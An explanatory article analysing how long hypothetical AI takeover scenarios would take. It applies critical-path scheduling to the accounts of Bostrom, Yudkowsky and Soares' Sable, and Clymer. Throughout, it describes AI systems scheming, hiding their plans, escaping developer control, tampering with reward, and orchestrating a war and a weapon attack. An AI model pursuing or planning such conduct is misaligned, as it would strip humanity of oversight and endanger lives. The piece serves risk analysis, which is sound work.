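# How long AI takeover scenarios take: step counts and durations across threat models

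## What takeover scenarios are and why their length matters

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems with goals that people do not share make the most consequential decisions, and people cannot reverse it. No takeover has happened. Takeover scenarios are written accounts of how the world might get from ordinary commercial AI to that point, and they differ considerably on how long this would take. The decisive part takes days in some scenarios and decades in others. In the decades-long scenarios, nobody living through it could name the day on which people lost control.

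Most of these accounts start from a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, describes two ways this can happen. Sometimes developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on a model's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, without making it right more often. At other times a model draws the wrong lesson from its training data. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

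A takeover requires much more than a misaligned system. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that sufficient safety measures might keep such a system under control. They graded 19 empirical studies of the traits a system would need to escape control, such as strategic deception, and judged the case for loss of control "weakly plausible". That grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability, and it covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Experts disagree widely. Some regard human extinction as a plausible result, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem in time.

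The definition excludes *human* takeover, in which whoever controls a very powerful AI uses it to seize power, and the AI does as they ask. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, treats this as a separate challenge.

### Three families of scenario

In a fast takeover, one AI system or a small group of them gains abilities far beyond those of people, in a world otherwise much like the present one, and takes control before institutions can react. The systems start without official powers or factories, and perhaps without permission to leave the computers on which their developers run them. They have to obtain whatever they need along the way, so these scenarios assume very high capability. People do little in these scenarios beyond building the system and perhaps releasing it, and after that they have no time to correct anything.

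AI systems that take over through AI-run institutions can succeed with less capability than a lone system starting from nothing, because they already direct physical resources. An AI-run institution is a company, agency or army in which AI systems make most of the operating decisions, whoever is formally in charge. People hand these decisions to the systems over a period of years, for ordinary reasons of cost and performance, and the systems later use that position to seize control. The seizure itself may be quick, perhaps in the confusion of a war or a natural disaster. These accounts also need a reason why people keep deploying the systems after warning signs appear. The usual explanation is competition, since a firm or state that stops would fall behind those that carry on.

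In gradual loss of control, AI systems take on more and more of society's work without ever seizing power. They pursue targets such as fewer reported crimes or higher reported satisfaction, which are close to what people want but not the same. Each handover looks sensible when it happens, but people lose influence until they no longer control anything important. They may go on living, even comfortably, but they cannot regain control.

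Most of the published scenarios differ on three variables. The first is whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, far faster than past progress would suggest. The second is whether a single system takes over or many do. The third is the kind of misalignment. Researchers call it an "outer" failure when the training objective itself rewards the wrong thing (as in the example of the evaluators whom the model learned to convince), and an "inner" failure when the system learns some goal other than the one in the objective (as with the coin).

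The speed of capability gains, the number of systems and the kind of misalignment all affect how long a takeover takes. A sudden jump in capability leaves no time for the cycle of accident and repair that fills the slow scenarios. Cooperating systems can pool their resources, so they can act while each is weaker than a lone system would need to be. The kind of misalignment changes when the point of no return comes, after which people could no longer regain control. A system whose goal is to make the world *look* good to human judges must first be able to manage what those judges see. A system with an unrelated goal only needs to stop people from taking back control, which is easier, so it can move sooner, other things being equal.

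The distinction between active and passive loss of control applies across the families. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a state in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The loss is active when the systems themselves undermine oversight, and passive when it results from broad adoption, as people come to rely on AI for decisions and other important functions. In the passive mechanism Uuk and colleagues describe, competition and trust lead people to delegate important decisions, which grow more complex or opaque until human oversight is no longer practical.

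Fast takeover is active throughout, while gradual loss of control is mostly passive. Scenarios in the institutional family usually start passive and end active, which makes their duration awkward to measure because the two parts need to be timed differently. Someone reconstructing the active part could, at least in principle, find a first irreversible move, but the passive part may not have one.

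The distinction also explains why some definitions of takeover are broader than others. In *Scheming AIs*, a study of whether models might perform well in training to gain power later, Carlsmith (2023) reserves the word for cases in which AI systems aim to cause, join or benefit from the disempowerment of humanity. He grants that people could lose power without any single system trying to bring that about, but he worries more about the deliberate kind. The broader definition at the start of this section includes both kinds because an estimate of duration has to cover gradual scenarios too. There is less evidence on the gradual scenarios. Uuk and colleagues excluded passive loss of control from their review, so their grade doesn't apply to it.

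### Takeoff speed and takeover duration

The terms "fast" and "slow" describe how quickly AI capabilities advance in a scenario, which is different from how long the AI takes to seize control. The two are easy to confuse because the best-known figures in the field are about capabilities.

They come from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to the book, Bostrom distinguishes a slow takeoff, which takes decades or centuries, from a moderate one, which takes months or years, and a fast one, which takes minutes to days. The clock starts when a machine reaches human-level general intelligence and stops when a machine is radically superintelligent. Bostrom models the interval with a simple relation:

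rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the effort rises, for example because the system begins to do research on itself, while the difficulty stays level or falls, intelligence grows faster and faster. Both quantities describe research on the system, and neither includes armies, courts, power stations or the people who run them, so "minutes to days" cannot be an estimate of how long it takes to get control of them.

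Bostrom's own takeover story has four phases, which *Superintelligence 8*, a later part of the same guide, sets out. First, researchers build a system that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. The system then becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and its intelligence explodes. Next, it prepares covertly, working out a long-term plan, appearing friendly and escaping human control if it needs to. Finally, it acts in the open. The takeoff belongs to the second phase, so it can be much shorter than the takeover. If a takeoff of one afternoon came before years of covert preparation, giving the afternoon as the length of the takeover would understate it by a factor of thousands.

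Waiting time runs from when a system first has a motive for takeover to its first irreversible move, and execution time runs from that move to the point of no return. Covert preparation therefore counts as waiting time as long as people could still undo everything the system has done, while the open phase counts as execution time. A slow takeoff can also precede a short execution, so neither duration can be inferred from the other. For example, AI might improve slowly for thirty years, with institutions handing over their operations one at a time, and the systems might then take control within a week.

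"Takeoff" has more than one definition. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes it as the passage from "a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one", which sounds like a takeover, and notes that the criteria are generally ambiguous. The group also reports a definition from the researcher Paul Christiano, based on economic output rather than intelligence or control, in which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Since "slow takeoff" can mean different things, it is worth checking which definition a scenario's author used before borrowing a number from the scenario.

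Bostrom's conclusion that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely has met plenty of resistance. *Superintelligence 6* credits one objection to the writer Kevin Kelly, who argues that faster thought cannot speed up progress much because slower processes soon limit it. This objection looks stronger against takeover than against takeoff, because a system might improve its own software without anything changing outside the data centre, but it could hardly take charge of a country that way.

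### The horizon a motive requires

The length of a takeover matters because a longer one gives people more time to notice and respond. Less obviously, length also helps determine which systems would have any motive to attempt a takeover.

Carlsmith argues that a system gains nothing from planning a takeover unless its goals reach far enough into the future to cover the takeover. Most systems in these stories want power in order to do something with it, so the goals have to reach a little further still, to a time when the power has been of use. As an inequality:

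horizon ≥ waiting time + execution time + time to use the power

The horizon here is how far into the future the system's goals extend. For this test, the waiting time has to start when the system weighs the plan, because the test is meant to determine whether the system has a motive.

Carlsmith's main example is a model that seeks reward only within its training episode, by which he means the stretch of time over which training actively pushes the model to do well. Suppose the episode lasts three months and no takeover will be feasible for at least six. The left side of the inequality is then three months, and the right side is at least six months plus the time needed to carry out the plan and enjoy the result. The condition fails, so the model has no reason to attempt a takeover or help another system with one. Carlsmith adds that if the model had evidence that other systems were planning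 a takeover, and could earn reward within its episode by reporting it, it would have an incentive to inform on them.

In Carlsmith's second example, the training episode lasts ten minutes, but the model has ended up caring about gold coins over the next six months. It could not escape or take over for at least a year, so the condition fails again. The model is "not patient enough," he writes, even though its goals extend thousands of times further than its training episode.

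If waiting and execution together took four months instead of a year, the same model would have two months left over. If it could do something worthwhile about coins in that time, it would pass the test with its goals unchanged. Carlsmith makes the same point about fast AI progress, which could shorten the necessary timescales in calendar time. Halving the estimated length of a takeover therefore halves the warning period and also brings in systems that the longer estimate had ruled out.

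This is reassuring only to the extent that the horizon is fixed, and it could lengthen in several ways. Developers want AI that can handle long projects and may well train it on long episodes, in which case a six-month minimum excludes little. The end of an episode can also be less definite than it looks. If developers sometimes go back and edit the reward for past behaviour, a model might come to care that nobody *ever* changes the recorded number, which is a goal with no end date. Some discussions go further and assume that an advanced system would be indifferent to when things happen, so it would give up a good deal now for control of distant galaxies millions of years later. That system would pass the test for any takeover of finite length. Carlsmith considers such goals possible but finds the arguments for expecting them by default fairly weak, and he notes that an incentive to train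 for next year's profit doesn't extend to profit over all time.

A system's concern for the future can also fade gradually. It may care a great deal about tomorrow and a little about next year, in which case a long takeover weakens the motive without removing it. A long enough horizon is also only a minimum condition for a motive. A patient system might still judge its chances poor, expect rival systems to take most of the gains, or do well enough by cooperating. Whether a system with a motive would wait or move early is a separate question.

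Scenarios with an active takeover require a system that has long-term goals and can work unaided for a long time, two properties that are also easy to confuse. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could not yet sustain the long autonomous operation that loss of control would likely require, although the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published by the evaluation group METR in January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. These figures measure only ability, since a model could complete a month-long project without having goals that extend past the deadline.

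The inequality does not apply to the passive scenarios, because it tests whether a system has a reason to plan a takeover, and a gradual loss of control does not require any system to plan one. Short horizons are a safeguard against planned takeovers, but not against this kind of loss. Thousands of systems that each consider only the next quarter's results could together leave people without control after thirty years.

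## Counting the steps and measuring the time

A takeover scenario rarely states in one place how long the takeover lasts. Readers have to work it out from scattered dates, phrases such as "within months" and the order of events. Project managers do something similar when they check whether a plan can meet its deadline, and their method carries over to scenarios with small changes. GAO's *Schedule Assessment Guide* explains it in detail (GAO is the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes). For a takeover scenario the procedure has five parts:

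1. Fix the start and end points.
2. Divide the story into stages, all at one level of detail.
3. Mark which stages depend on which.
4. Give each stage a length, and note whether the author states it or the reader has inferred it.
5. Find the critical path, the longest chain of dependent stages. Its length is the shortest possible total.

GAO's *A Process for Creating and Maintaining Reliable Schedules* follows nearly the same order: list the activities, sequence them, estimate their durations, then check the critical path. Choosing the end points takes more thought in a takeover scenario than in a building project, where everyone knows what a finished building looks like.

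### Where the count starts and ends

The right starting point depends on what the estimate is for. For Carlsmith's condition, the count starts when the system weighs the plan. Starting at the first irreversible move gives only the execution time, which is useful for comparing how fast different scenarios unfold once they are under way. But it leaves out the preparation, when people could have stopped the system most easily. Someone planning a response may prefer to start at the first sign that people could have noticed, since nobody can respond before then. Starting at a capability milestone, such as the first human-level system, makes the result easy to compare with published forecasts, but the result then includes the takeoff as well as the takeover.

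In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo argues for measuring up to the point of no return, the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI can no longer reduce it much. He was thinking of career plans. Work that produces results after that day comes too late, even if AI systems take political control only years afterwards. Visible harm is a tempting alternative end point because authors describe it vividly and readers can agree on when it happens.

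Kokotajlo gives three examples of how this could happen. A superhuman system might still be confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and rival developers are about to release their own, with no time left to dissuade them. Weak AI systems might be earning so much money across the economy that political opposition blocks any slowdown. Or AI persuasion tools might have made public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously.

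The confined system has not made any move yet, so its execution time is zero, even though conquering the world might still take it years. An estimate for such a story should give those later years separately.

The point of no return is hard to date because it depends on a judgement about what people could still have done, and two careful readers may place it years apart. Kokotajlo allows that people might lose their influence on the future over several years, and that the loss might already have begun. For a scenario like that, a range is more accurate than a single date. It could run from the last time people could clearly have recovered control to the first time they clearly could not.

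### Stages and the critical path

A stage ends with a result that later parts of the story depend on. A scenario may have ten pages on one week and a sentence on the next two years, so the division should follow these results rather than the page count. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* has a useful rule for the level of detail, which is to split a four-month activity into two two-month activities if it delivers something critical halfway through.

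Splitting a stage in two can change the total time. Suppose a three-month stage follows a four-month activity but needs only its halfway result. Counted as two whole stages, they take seven months. If the four-month activity is split in half, the three-month stage can start at the end of month two while the second half continues, and the total falls to five months.

Waiting periods should count as separate stages. GAO's *Common Barriers to a Valid Critical Path* gives the example of a one-day building inspection followed by two days of paperwork, which appear in the schedule only as a gap between activities. Managers would see the inspection as critical and try to speed it up, even though the paperwork was causing the delay. Similarly, if a scenario jumps ahead two years, the reader should treat the jump as a stage and ask what the system was waiting for.

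Some activities last as long as the rest of the work does. General project management is an example in construction schedules, and GAO warns against letting it determine the length of the project. Staying hidden is a similar activity in many takeover scenarios. It continues until the system no longer needs to hide, so it adds no time of its own.

A stage depends on an earlier one if it could not have started unless the earlier one had finished. The order of events in the narrative is weak evidence of dependence, because a writer has to describe even simultaneous events one after the other.

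Take an invented scenario in which a system needs a new kind of machine. It applies for a permit, which takes one month, and designs the machine, which takes six. Both stages start on the same day. Building the machine takes another three months and cannot begin until the permit and the design are ready. The total is:

max(1, 6) + 3 = 9 months

Adding all three lengths gives 10 months, which is wrong because the permit and the design overlap. The critical path runs through the design and the building work. The permit could arrive five months late without delaying anything, and GAO's *Ten Best Practices* calls this spare time "float". An estimator with only an hour should therefore spend it on the six-month and three-month figures, because even a large error in the length of the permit stage would probably not change the total.

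### Thinking time and outside delay

A system that thinks faster than people shortens only the part of a plan that consists of thinking. Suppose a plan takes people 24 months, of which 18 are thinking and 6 are delay from outside, such as waiting for deliveries or for other people's decisions. If none of this overlaps, then:

calendar time = thinking time / speed-up + outside delay

At 50 times human speed, the plan takes 18/50 + 6 months, or about 6.4 months. The 6 months are the irreducible time, which would remain even if thinking were instantaneous. At 1,000 times human speed, the plan would take only about ten days less. Faster thinking alone could make the、whole plan at most four times as fast, whereas halving the outside delay would save three months. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who described it for computers in 1967.

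Speeding up thought can also change which stages are critical, so the critical path has to be worked out again after every change of speed. In the machine example, suppose the design consists entirely of thinking, and faster thought does not shorten the permit or the building work. At 50 times human speed, the design takes less than four days. The one-month permit is now the longer of the two parallel stages, and the total falls from nine months to four. Shortening the design but keeping the old critical path would give 3.1 months, which is too low because it leaves out the wait for the permit.

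Running more copies of a system is different from running one copy faster. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. Adding any number of today's engineers would not double its productivity within ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Similarly, extra computing power lets researchers run more experiments at once, but each experiment contains calculations that have to wait for earlier ones.

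Trammell adds that better tools, including better robots, might later allow the factory to be rebuilt much more quickly; the limit therefore may not be permanent. Better thinking can also lead to a plan with less waiting. An irreducible time thus applies only to a particular plan carried out with particular tools. How long physical stages actually take is a separate question.

Published forecasts can change a lot if even a little of the work cannot be sped up. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, comes with a model of how fast AI research could go once AI does most of it. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* lists the model's median estimates, including 95 years for the last stretch, from a superintelligent AI researcher to a system much better than people at every cognitive task. That is how long human researchers would need without AI help or extra computing power.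 At the 250-fold speed-up that the model assumes for the start of this stretch, the work would take less than five months. If one per cent of it could not be sped up, it would take about 16 months.

The post argued that speed-ups of this size require nearly every detail of research to accelerate, which its author doubted. *AI 2027* answered this kind of objection by arguing that even if running experiments took half of researchers' time and got no faster, an AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the rate of progress. *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* withdrew part of the objection for a different reason. The *AI 2027* milestones turned out to cover almost everything that goes into improving AI, which left few slow activities outside them. It added that milestones this broad might take longer to reach.

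### Why a step count means little by itself

The number of steps in a scenario doesn't determine how long it takes or how likely it is. A thousand steps can run in parallel in an afternoon, and a single step can take two years. GAO likewise advises against judging a critical path by the number of activities it contains, because that number depends on how closely managers want to monitor the work.

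The argument that many steps make success unlikely comes from multiplying probabilities. If all N steps of a plan are necessary and each succeeds independently with probability p, the plan succeeds with probability p^N. Ten steps at 90% each give 0.9^10, or about 35%. At 99% each, the chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026).

Small gains in reliability therefore allow much longer plans. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) works out how long a task can be for a chosen chance of success, assuming that every step is equally reliable and that any error is fatal. The relation is:

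number of steps = ln(chance of success) / ln(p)

Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing from 69 to 693. This calculation assumes constant accuracy and no recovery from mistakes, but the same paper found that real language models' accuracy changes during a task and that they sometimes correct their own mistakes.

A plan with ten steps, each 90% likely to succeed, can be much more likely to work if it allows for failure. If the system can try each step twice, and the two tries are independent, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole plan about 90% of the time. If each step takes a month, the retries would add about a month on average. Running three independent attempts at the whole plan in parallel, without retries, would give a 72% chance that at least one succeeds, without adding any time. A second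 route to the same result helps in much the same way as a second try.

How much extra attempts would help a takeover depends on what happens after one fails. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes software that improved an AI agent's success on long tasks by letting it return to an earlier state and try another path. But a system attempting a takeover could not make people forget what they had noticed. One discovered attempt might also end the others, in which case three parallel attempts would be far from independent and might do worse than one.

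The apparent odds also depend on how finely an analyst divides the plan, so a probability per step is meaningless unless the size of a step is specified. If an analyst cuts the same ten steps into a hundred, the plan should still succeed 35% of the time, which requires each small step to succeed about 99% of the time. An analyst who kept the figure of 90% would get odds of about 1 in 38,000.

Dependence between steps can matter even more. If the main uncertainty is whether the system is capable enough at all, a system that succeeds at one step will tend to succeed at the others. Ten steps that each have a 90% chance of success could then all succeed up to 90% of the time. If no two steps ever failed together, the chance of complete success could be zero.

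Research on today's AI agents shows how hard it is to choose a rule for this. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. The longest task it could complete 80% of the time would then be about a third as long as the longest it could complete half the time. Ord later concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on.

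*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the data cannot show that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works on a task. If some tasks are easy and others hard, the agents still working after an hour will mostly be on easy tasks, so the risk will seem to fall even if it is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same task could separate the two explanations, but this test isn't possible for a takeover.

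Recovery from errors probably matters more than the number of steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models an agent that sometimes catches its errors and sometimes fails because of them, and finds that long-run survival depends mainly on how often it catches them. Suppose an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of becoming fatal at each step. If the agent has a 45% chance of catching it at each step, it will catch nine in ten errors before they become fatal. Current agents seem poor at this. In 2,518 recorded runs that the paper cites, they often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors.

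### Long plans in an unpredictable world

A long plan also has to work despite events nobody foresaw. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman centre their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* on this problem. They accept for the sake of argument that AI will far outperform people in many fields and that some systems will carry out strategies lasting years. But they doubt that such a system would have a large advantage over people using strong AI tools, even if those tools had only short-term goals.

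Barak and Edelman compare strategy with weather forecasting. A model with more data and computing power beats a simple one over days or weeks, but further ahead its lead shrinks until it does no better than a rule of thumb. They expect companies and countries to be similarly hard to predict, because so many people are reacting to one another. Extra intelligence should therefore help most with work that someone can check soon, such as engineering, and least with long-range strategy. In their thought experiment, an all-AI firm competes with a firm that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and they see little evidence that the all-AI firm would win.

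If they are right, a scenario is less plausible the more it relies on one system predicting years ahead how people will respond. Most of this criticism would not apply to a system that planned one week at a time and revised its plans as it went.

A commenter on the essay replied that AI systems might not need long-range planning. Even if they were superhuman only at short tasks, people would come to depend on them to prevent or contain harm from other AI systems. If misalignment were widespread, the defending systems might join in disempowering people.

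The commenter also described how training on short tasks could produce longer-term goals. Suppose a system tampers with the measurements that decide its reward, and its developers discover this weeks later and train it not to. It may learn to stop tampering, or it may learn to tamper only in ways that nobody will catch later, which would give it a reason to care about what happens weeks from now.

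Edelman asked in response whether the defending systems were supposed to have long-term goals, particularly ones that would lead them to cooperate against people. He also expected companies to act against tampering because it would hurt their profits. But he agreed that his argument could not rule out catastrophe, though it should lower some people's estimates of the risk. He also conceded that the essay's weakest evidence might be the test scores suggesting that chief executives need less cognitive skill than engineers or doctors.

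The disagreement depends largely on Edelman's question about cooperation. Defending systems with short, unrelated goals have no obvious reason to join a takeover, so the commenter would need to explain why they would act together. The commenter's reply is strongest for scenarios in which people have already handed over defence and administration to AI, because the systems would then need to cooperate only briefly. Such a scenario can last for years without any single plan lasting that long. The length of tasks AI can complete has grown since 2022, but this does not settle the disagreement, because Barak and Edelman compare AI with people who have AI help.

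### Errors that spoil an estimate

Adding up the lengths of parallel stages makes a scenario look too long, as with the permit and the design. Using the typical length of the longest parallel stage instead tends to make it look too short. The next stage has to wait for whichever parallel stage finishes last, and with several of them there is a good chance that at least one runs late. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives an example in which two independent activities each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both finish on time is 36%, and with a third such activity the chance that all three do is 22%.

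Estimates also go wrong when they mix calendar time with subjective time, the time a person would need for the same thinking. If a system running at 50 times human speed "spends a year" on a plan, that could mean a calendar year or about a week. All durations have to be in calendar time before anyone adds them. A quoted speed may also describe how fast a system finishes tasks, which can differ from how fast it thinks. *AI 2027*, for example, defines a superhuman coder partly as one that finishes tasks 30 times faster than the best engineer. Such a figure already includes some of the time spent waiting, so adding the same waiting again would count it twice.

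Finishing a step early doesn't always shorten the whole process. In one of GAO's construction examples, the crew can work on weekends but the inspector comes only from Monday to Friday, so finishing on Saturday instead of Sunday saves no time. Similarly, an AI system that completed an application late on a Friday would have to wait for the government office to open on Monday.

The dates in a scenario can differ from its writers' forecasts. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave only a 20% chance that events would move at least as fast as in the scenario, in which superintelligence arrives in December 2027. His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo later moved his own forecast to a later date, as the Irish Examiner reported in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, and has since moved it earlier again. The intervals between a scenario's dates are also assumptions, but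 readers can judge them separately from the start year, because a scenario that starts five years late could still unfold at the same pace.

Ending the count at visible harm overstates how long people have to act. If people lose control in the fourth year of a scenario and the harm appears in the ninth, this count gives them nine years to respond, even though anything they do after the fourth would come too late. The error hardly matters in a takeover that lasts a few days, but it could add decades to the estimate for a gradual one.

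## Fast takeover in days to months

Writers who expect a fast takeover often give the order of events but almost no durations, as in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *AGI ruin* (2022). Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give more durations in the story at the centre of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). That story takes a little over three years, though they believe the same thing could happen far faster. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), a short story by the AI safety researcher Clymer, gives the fullest set of dates. In it, society collapses about ten months after the system turns against its developer.

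### Two accounts without dates

Bostrom's four phases must happen in order because each needs the result of the one before. *Superintelligence* (2020), a set of reading notes on the chapter, quotes him as saying that the intelligence explosion ends when the system is "strongly superintelligent". Covert preparation gives way to open action once the system is capable enough that it no longer needs secrecy.

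Since the four phases do not overlap, the total time is the sum of their durations. Bostrom's takeoff speeds give a duration for the intelligence explosion, but the other three phases have no estimates. Covert preparation is the hardest to guess because Bostrom's description fits both planning alone and planning combined with gathering money, machines or allies. A fast enough thinker could finish the planning in an afternoon, but if the phase includes gathering resources, it lasts as long as that takes.

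Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* lists 43 reasons why AI more capable than people is likely to be lethal. It describes the takeover itself in only a few sentences in the edition published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he has long worked. In that scenario, the system gains access to the outside world and gets people to make a first tool for it. It uses that tool to build self-replicating machinery, and when the machinery has spread across the planet, the system uses it as a weapon everywhere at once.

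The only duration in the passage is for the attack itself, in which everybody might die "within the same second". The earlier stages could take days or years without contradicting anything Yudkowsky wrote.

| Account | Stage | Stated length | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Researchers build a system that helps to improve itself | None | How useful it must be before the count starts |
| Bostrom | Intelligence explosion | Minutes to days if fast, months or years if moderate | Which speed applies |
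| Bostrom | Covert preparation | None | Whether it involves more than planning |
| Bostrom | Open action | None | When people could last have stopped it |
| *AGI Ruin* | Access to the outside world | None | How soon after training it happens |
| *AGI Ruin* | People make a first tool | None | How many attempts it takes |
| *AGI Ruin* | The tool builds machinery that copies itself | None | How much testing the design needs |
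| *AGI Ruin* | The machinery spreads | None | How fast it multiplies |
| *AGI Ruin* | Attack | One second | Nothing |

The essay also gives figures for the leading developer's head start and for the speed of machine learning, which are not takeover times. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer has a system able to destroy the world, five more developers will have one. He also points out that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, overtook all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. This is good evidence that a machine can learn very fast, but AlphaZero played inside a computer, where it could lose a game without consequences and start the next immediately. Few stages of a takeover allow such quick and harmless trial and error.

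### A three-year story that could have been shorter

In the story by Yudkowsky and Soares, a company tests a new system, Sable, overnight on hard mathematical problems. During the run, Sable forms its own plan without the company noticing. SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the stages that follow and gives durations for most of them.

| Stage | Stated length |
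|---|---|
| Overnight test, during which Sable forms its plan | 16 hours |
| The company updates Sable and releases it to businesses | Days |
| Sable gains control of systems outside the company, and then of a smaller model that the public uses | None |
| Sable gathers money and helpers | 2 months |
| Further growth, until rival AI projects become its main worry | 3 months |
| Sable holds back its rivals and prepares a weapon | None |
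| The weapon kills a tenth of the population, and resistance to automation ends | 6 months |
| Deaths continue, and factories begin to make robots to replace workers | 1 year |
| Further decline, with people and robots running industry together | 1 year |
| Sable comes to understand its own workings and makes itself superintelligent | 3 years after the test |
| The superintelligence develops factories the size of molecules | About 1 week |
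| Human extinction | None |

The stages with stated lengths of a month or more add up to 35 months. If Sable becomes superintelligent after three years, about one month remains for everything without a stated length, including all preparation of the weapon. If the first of the two years instead begins with the attack, it includes the six months, so the sum is 29 months and seven remain. Neither reading contradicts the story, but the first gives Sable very little time for what may be its hardest physical task.

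The point of no return probably comes well before extinction. Nobody resists automation any more once a tenth of the population has died, which happens 12 or 18 months after the test, depending on the reading. An earlier date is also defensible, because by then Sable has been running for months on computers its developer does not know about. Counting to extinction would add at least a year and a half, during which people go to work and build robots but have no realistic way to reverse the takeover.

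Sable takes so long mostly because of a research problem, not a physical delay. According to SuperSummary, Sable tries to improve itself early on but finds that further training would alter its goals, the same alignment problem its developers have. It therefore needs to understand its own mind first, and that breakthrough takes three years. More or better thinking could shorten this a great deal.

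Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the story's timeline might be shorter. On a page of the book's website, *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they describe the story as "especially slow and comprehensible" among the plausible ones. The company could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have jumped from the overnight test to the superintelligence. That version would still include the 16 hours and the one week, plus the time spent on self-improvement. If self-improvement took a few days, the total would be about two weeks. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore regard durations that differ by a factor of nearly eighty as plausible, depending on whether one obstacle exists.

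A person would need 14,000 years to think everything Sable thinks in its 16 hours, according to the authors' estimate, quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a list of changes made for a video version. Sable reasons in vectors, which are lists of numbers, and produces 100 of them per second on each of 200,000 chips. The estimate counts each vector as one English word and assumes the person thinks 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day.

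Most of those fourteen thousand years come from running many chips at once. Each chip runs at a hundred words a second, only 30 times as fast as a person thinking at 200 words a minute, so it gets through about a month of that person's thinking overnight. The chips share what they learn, and a vector may carry more meaning than a word, so Sable could do better than 200,000 people working separately for a month. But the formula for calendar time shouldn't use the fourteen thousand years, at least for reasoning in which each thought depends on the one before.

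### Clymer's story as a worked example

Clymer calls his story his worst nightmare and says it is not a prediction. Most of its dates have passed without any such event, but readers can still judge the intervals between them.

The two years in the title run from February 2025, when a fictional company releases an AI that can use a computer, to January 2027, when 3% of the world's population is left alive. Thirteen of those 23 months are the takeoff, when AI is getting better. The system that later takes over starts out as capable as a top researcher and works at ten times human speed. Its speed reaches 20 times human speed within weeks, 100 times a few weeks later, and eventually levels off at around 1,000 times.

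At some point during the takeoff, the system acquires its own goals and decides to be patient. Clymer doesn't say when this happens, but the wait ends in March 2026, when the system stops worrying about discovery and turns on its developer. The stages below are coded from that point.

| Stage | Date or length in the story | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The system gains control of its developer's systems | March 2026 | No longer fearing discovery |
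| Copies spread to other countries and acquire computing power | A few months | Control of the developer's systems |
| The system develops a weapon | 3 months, then 1 month | Money, laboratories and human staff |
| It sets off a war between the United States and China | March to July 2026 | Access to both governments' communications |
| The two countries use up most of their long-range missiles | 2 weeks | The war |
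| It uses the weapon | June 2026 | The weapon and the war |
| Society collapses, with 3% of people left alive | By January 2027 | The attack |
| Robots come to outnumber human labourers | By 2031 | Industrial bases prepared before the attack |

The dates of the war and the attack conflict. The war starts in July 2026 and the attack comes two weeks later, yet Clymer dates the attack to June. Other intervals in the story help show which detail is wrong. The weapon takes four months from the turn in March, and the attack follows four weeks after the weapon is ready.

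All of these fit together if the system turns on its developer in the first half of March. The weapon is then ready in the first half of July, the war starts in the second half, and the attack falls between 29 July and 14 August. "June" looks like a slip, because keeping it would mean moving the war and leave at most three months for a weapon that takes four. Two details elsewhere in the story suggest an even later date. Californians still treat humanoid robots as a curiosity in August 2026, and long afterwards the survivors mentally go over "every day before September 2026", as though that was when their old lives ended.

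| End point | Date used | Time since the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, by the month Clymer gives | June 2026 | About 3 months |
| Attack, worked out from the intervals | Around the start of August 2026 | About 5 months |
| Attack, if ordinary life ends in September | September 2026 | About 6 months |
| Collapse of society | January 2027 | About 10 months |
| Robots outnumber human labourers | 2031 | Nearly 5 years |

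The takeover takes ten months if measured to the collapse, regardless of when the attack happens. If the attack is treated as the point of no return, it takes between three and six months, depending on the attack date. A later attack also leaves less time afterward for an emergency response, about four months instead of seven. Reporting only "about ten months" can therefore hide an error in the attack date that would matter a lot to someone planning such a response.

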